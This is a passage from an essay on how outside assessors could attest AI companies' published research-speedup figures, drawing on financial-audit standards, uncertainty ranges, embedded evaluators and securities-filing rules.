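| Researcher uplift, adjusted for withheld tasks | 3.2 | 2.6 to 4.0 | 1.5 to 1.8 | Up from 2.8, adding 0.08 |
| Exponent on labor | 0.55 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.3 to 1.8 | Up from 0.50, adding 0.07 |
| Share of progress that comes from better algorithms | Two thirds | One half to four fifths | 1.4 to 1.7 | None |
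| All three inputs at their low or high ends | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1.2 to 2.3 | Not shown |

The company could truthfully announce that its speedup had risen from 1.45 to 1.60, but the last column shows that almost half of the rise came from a new assumption about the value of labor. Level 3 disclosures similarly list gains separately from purchases and transfers, because a fund can report more assets without any of its investments gaining value.

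The three inputs together can take the result to 2, though none does so alone. If their errors are unrelated, all three are unlikely to be at the high end, and a rough calculation gives a range of 1.2 to 1.9. If the same optimistic or cautious person chose all three, the wider range of 1.2 to 2.3 is safer. So whether this company might have crossed its limit depends on how the inputs are related. A table with a row for each input would not show this by itself, so the company should also explain how it combined them.

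The notes should also state the exact definition, the staff covered, which tools count as "AI", and how many people refused to join the trial. A competitor would learn little from most of this. If the company considers some inputs too sensitive to publish, it could publish the final range and give those inputs to the assessor.

### Does a signature make the number look too precise?

The strongest objection to signing at all is that readers remember the number and the signature but forget the range. News reports omitted METR's restriction to well-specified tasks, and they would probably omit the range around a signed "1.6" even more often.

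Christensen and colleagues argued that accounting estimates had become much more uncertain, while the format of the accounts, the auditor's report and the assurance given on estimates had hardly changed. They discuss changes to both reporting and auditing standards. For a speedup figure, the equivalent changes would be to print the range wherever the number appears, and to use different forms of opinion for a count of experiments and for a guess at how fast the research would have gone without AI.

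In *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates*, Bell and Griffin (2012) proposed that companies disclose how accurate their past estimates were and how uncertain their current ones are, alongside changes in how auditors work and what they tell readers. They considered this the most practical answer to concerns about whether anyone can verify such values.

A speedup figure can't be checked against a later outcome, but a company could disclose how accurate its past benchmark forecasts were or how its staff did on calibration tests. Readers would learn more from "In our last calibration, staff overestimated their speedup by 30 percent" than from a paragraph about inherent limitations.

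Better disclosure doesn't answer another version of the objection. Bodkin and colleagues describe a survey of 25 AI researchers in which participants doubted that anyone could define an effective red line for automated AI research. One thought that the more concrete a red line became, the less it related to the danger people worried about. Attestation pushes a company and its assessor toward concrete measures. They might settle on time saved on 50 coding tasks because they can measure it well, and end up certifying something that no longer matters much.

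The case for signing something anyway is that readers otherwise get the company's number unchecked. Even a modest engagement could have caught the miscount in Anthropic's 16-person survey, or established whether the company had changed the definition of its code count before the jump to 45-fold. Companies also tend to keep better records when they know somebody will ask for them. Even a wide range is useful, because a regulator who learns that 1.2 and 2.3 are both reasonable knows not to treat 1.6 as proof that the company is below its limit.

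The objection seems decisive against a reasonable assurance opinion on a figure of 1.6 with no range. Limited assurance on the same figure might be worse, because the assessor does less work and many readers would notice only the signature. The objection is much weaker when the assessor signs a range and states the limit plainly, since readers can hardly conclude that the assessor knows the speedup to one decimal place.

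### Evaluators inside the company

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and called on other leading AI companies to do the same. In the passage Gyges quotes, the evaluators' job includes reporting incidents and verifying that a company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei called this the key step in making it possible to verify any commitment to slow down. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

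Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and in October it was in early talks with several other organizations, including Hugging Face. (Anthropic has another reviewer that costs it less. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews one of the risk assessments, which may catch mistakes but is obviously not independent.)

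Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late for some of the worst risks, and that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator, but the argument also applies to speedup figures. An assessor who arrives in October can recalculate a trial that ended in September, but one who was there in July could also have watched the company draw up the task list and asked staff which tasks they had left out. Bias is the hardest thing to rule out afterward, so being there early could determine whether the assessor signs a range or issues no report.

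Under the current terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes. For a speedup report, the assessor should get written agreement at the start that the estimate, the range and the statement about the limit never fall into those categories. Otherwise the company could redact "and may exceed 2" after seeing the result, which would give it most of the power of a veto.

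Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, whereas METR can only publish. Examiners also don't sign the bank's accounts, which is the job of an auditor the bank hires. So even very good embedded evaluators wouldn't remove the need to decide who signs what. Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

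The drawback of long stays is that evaluators may become friends with the people they evaluate. American rules require the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step aside after five years. Six evaluators who share an office with the research staff might need a shorter limit.

Adding evaluators could also produce more incompatible numbers. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators' results are hard to compare when their methods are inconsistent. If METR reported 1.9 and Accenture reported 1.4, the company could quote whichever it preferred unless both had followed the same criteria.

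Stricter levels of assurance would not fix that. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposed scale that runs from AAL-1 (limited assurance) to AAL-4 (very high assurance). From AAL-2 upward, auditors would have deep access for months and could interview staff. The scale describes how thoroughly an assessor looked, so even an AAL-4 assessor might have to report a range from 1.2 to 2.3.

### Securities filings and new laws

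Anthropic put its 45-fold code figure in a securities filing. Auditors ordinarily don't have to check such a figure, though some investors may have assumed that one had. Under the PCAOB's standard AS 2710, the auditor reads the other information in an annual report that contains audited accounts and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with them, but has no duty to corroborate it. The accounts contain no line for code per engineer, so even a badly wrong figure would rarely contradict them.

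But the auditor can't ignore a known error. Suppose the auditor learns, while testing software costs, that the company counted only merged code in 2024 but all code in 2026. If that makes the published multiple materially misleading, the auditor must raise this with management, and may need legal advice if management refuses to correct the figure.

Different rules apply to a prospectus for a sale of shares. The auditor has to make sure the prospectus doesn't use the auditor's name in a way that suggests more responsibility than the auditor has accepted. The banks selling the shares usually also ask the auditor for a comfort letter confirming that certain figures agree with the company's records. PCAOB rules largely restrict that letter to figures from accounting records that are subject to the company's financial controls. Spending on computing power would usually qualify, but a speedup figure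 wouldn't.

SEC guidance from 2020 calls for companies that publish performance metrics to define them, explain how they calculate them and disclose important changes of method. A company that followed this guidance would already disclose much of the information in the table above, but nobody would have attested it.

Among this year's proposals, OpenAI's June plan for periodic outside evaluations comes closest to requiring verification. The White House accord is a pledge, and the two California bills that OpenAI endorsed are more about who may assess AI systems than about which numbers assessors must check. Bodkin and colleagues also cite a proposal by Hadfield and Clark (2026) for government-licensed private regulators that would verify whether AI developers comply with the rules. These regulators could check a speedup figure only if a rule required developers to provide one.

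Lawmakers who want these figures verified should specify the type of report. The Center for Audit Quality (2022) warned that laws and contracts can be vague about this, and that the parties to a contract demanding an "audit" may still have to work out whether they need an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures. If a law required only that companies have their speedup figures "audited", a company might try to comply by paying someone to check 200 task records without giving an opinion on the speedup.
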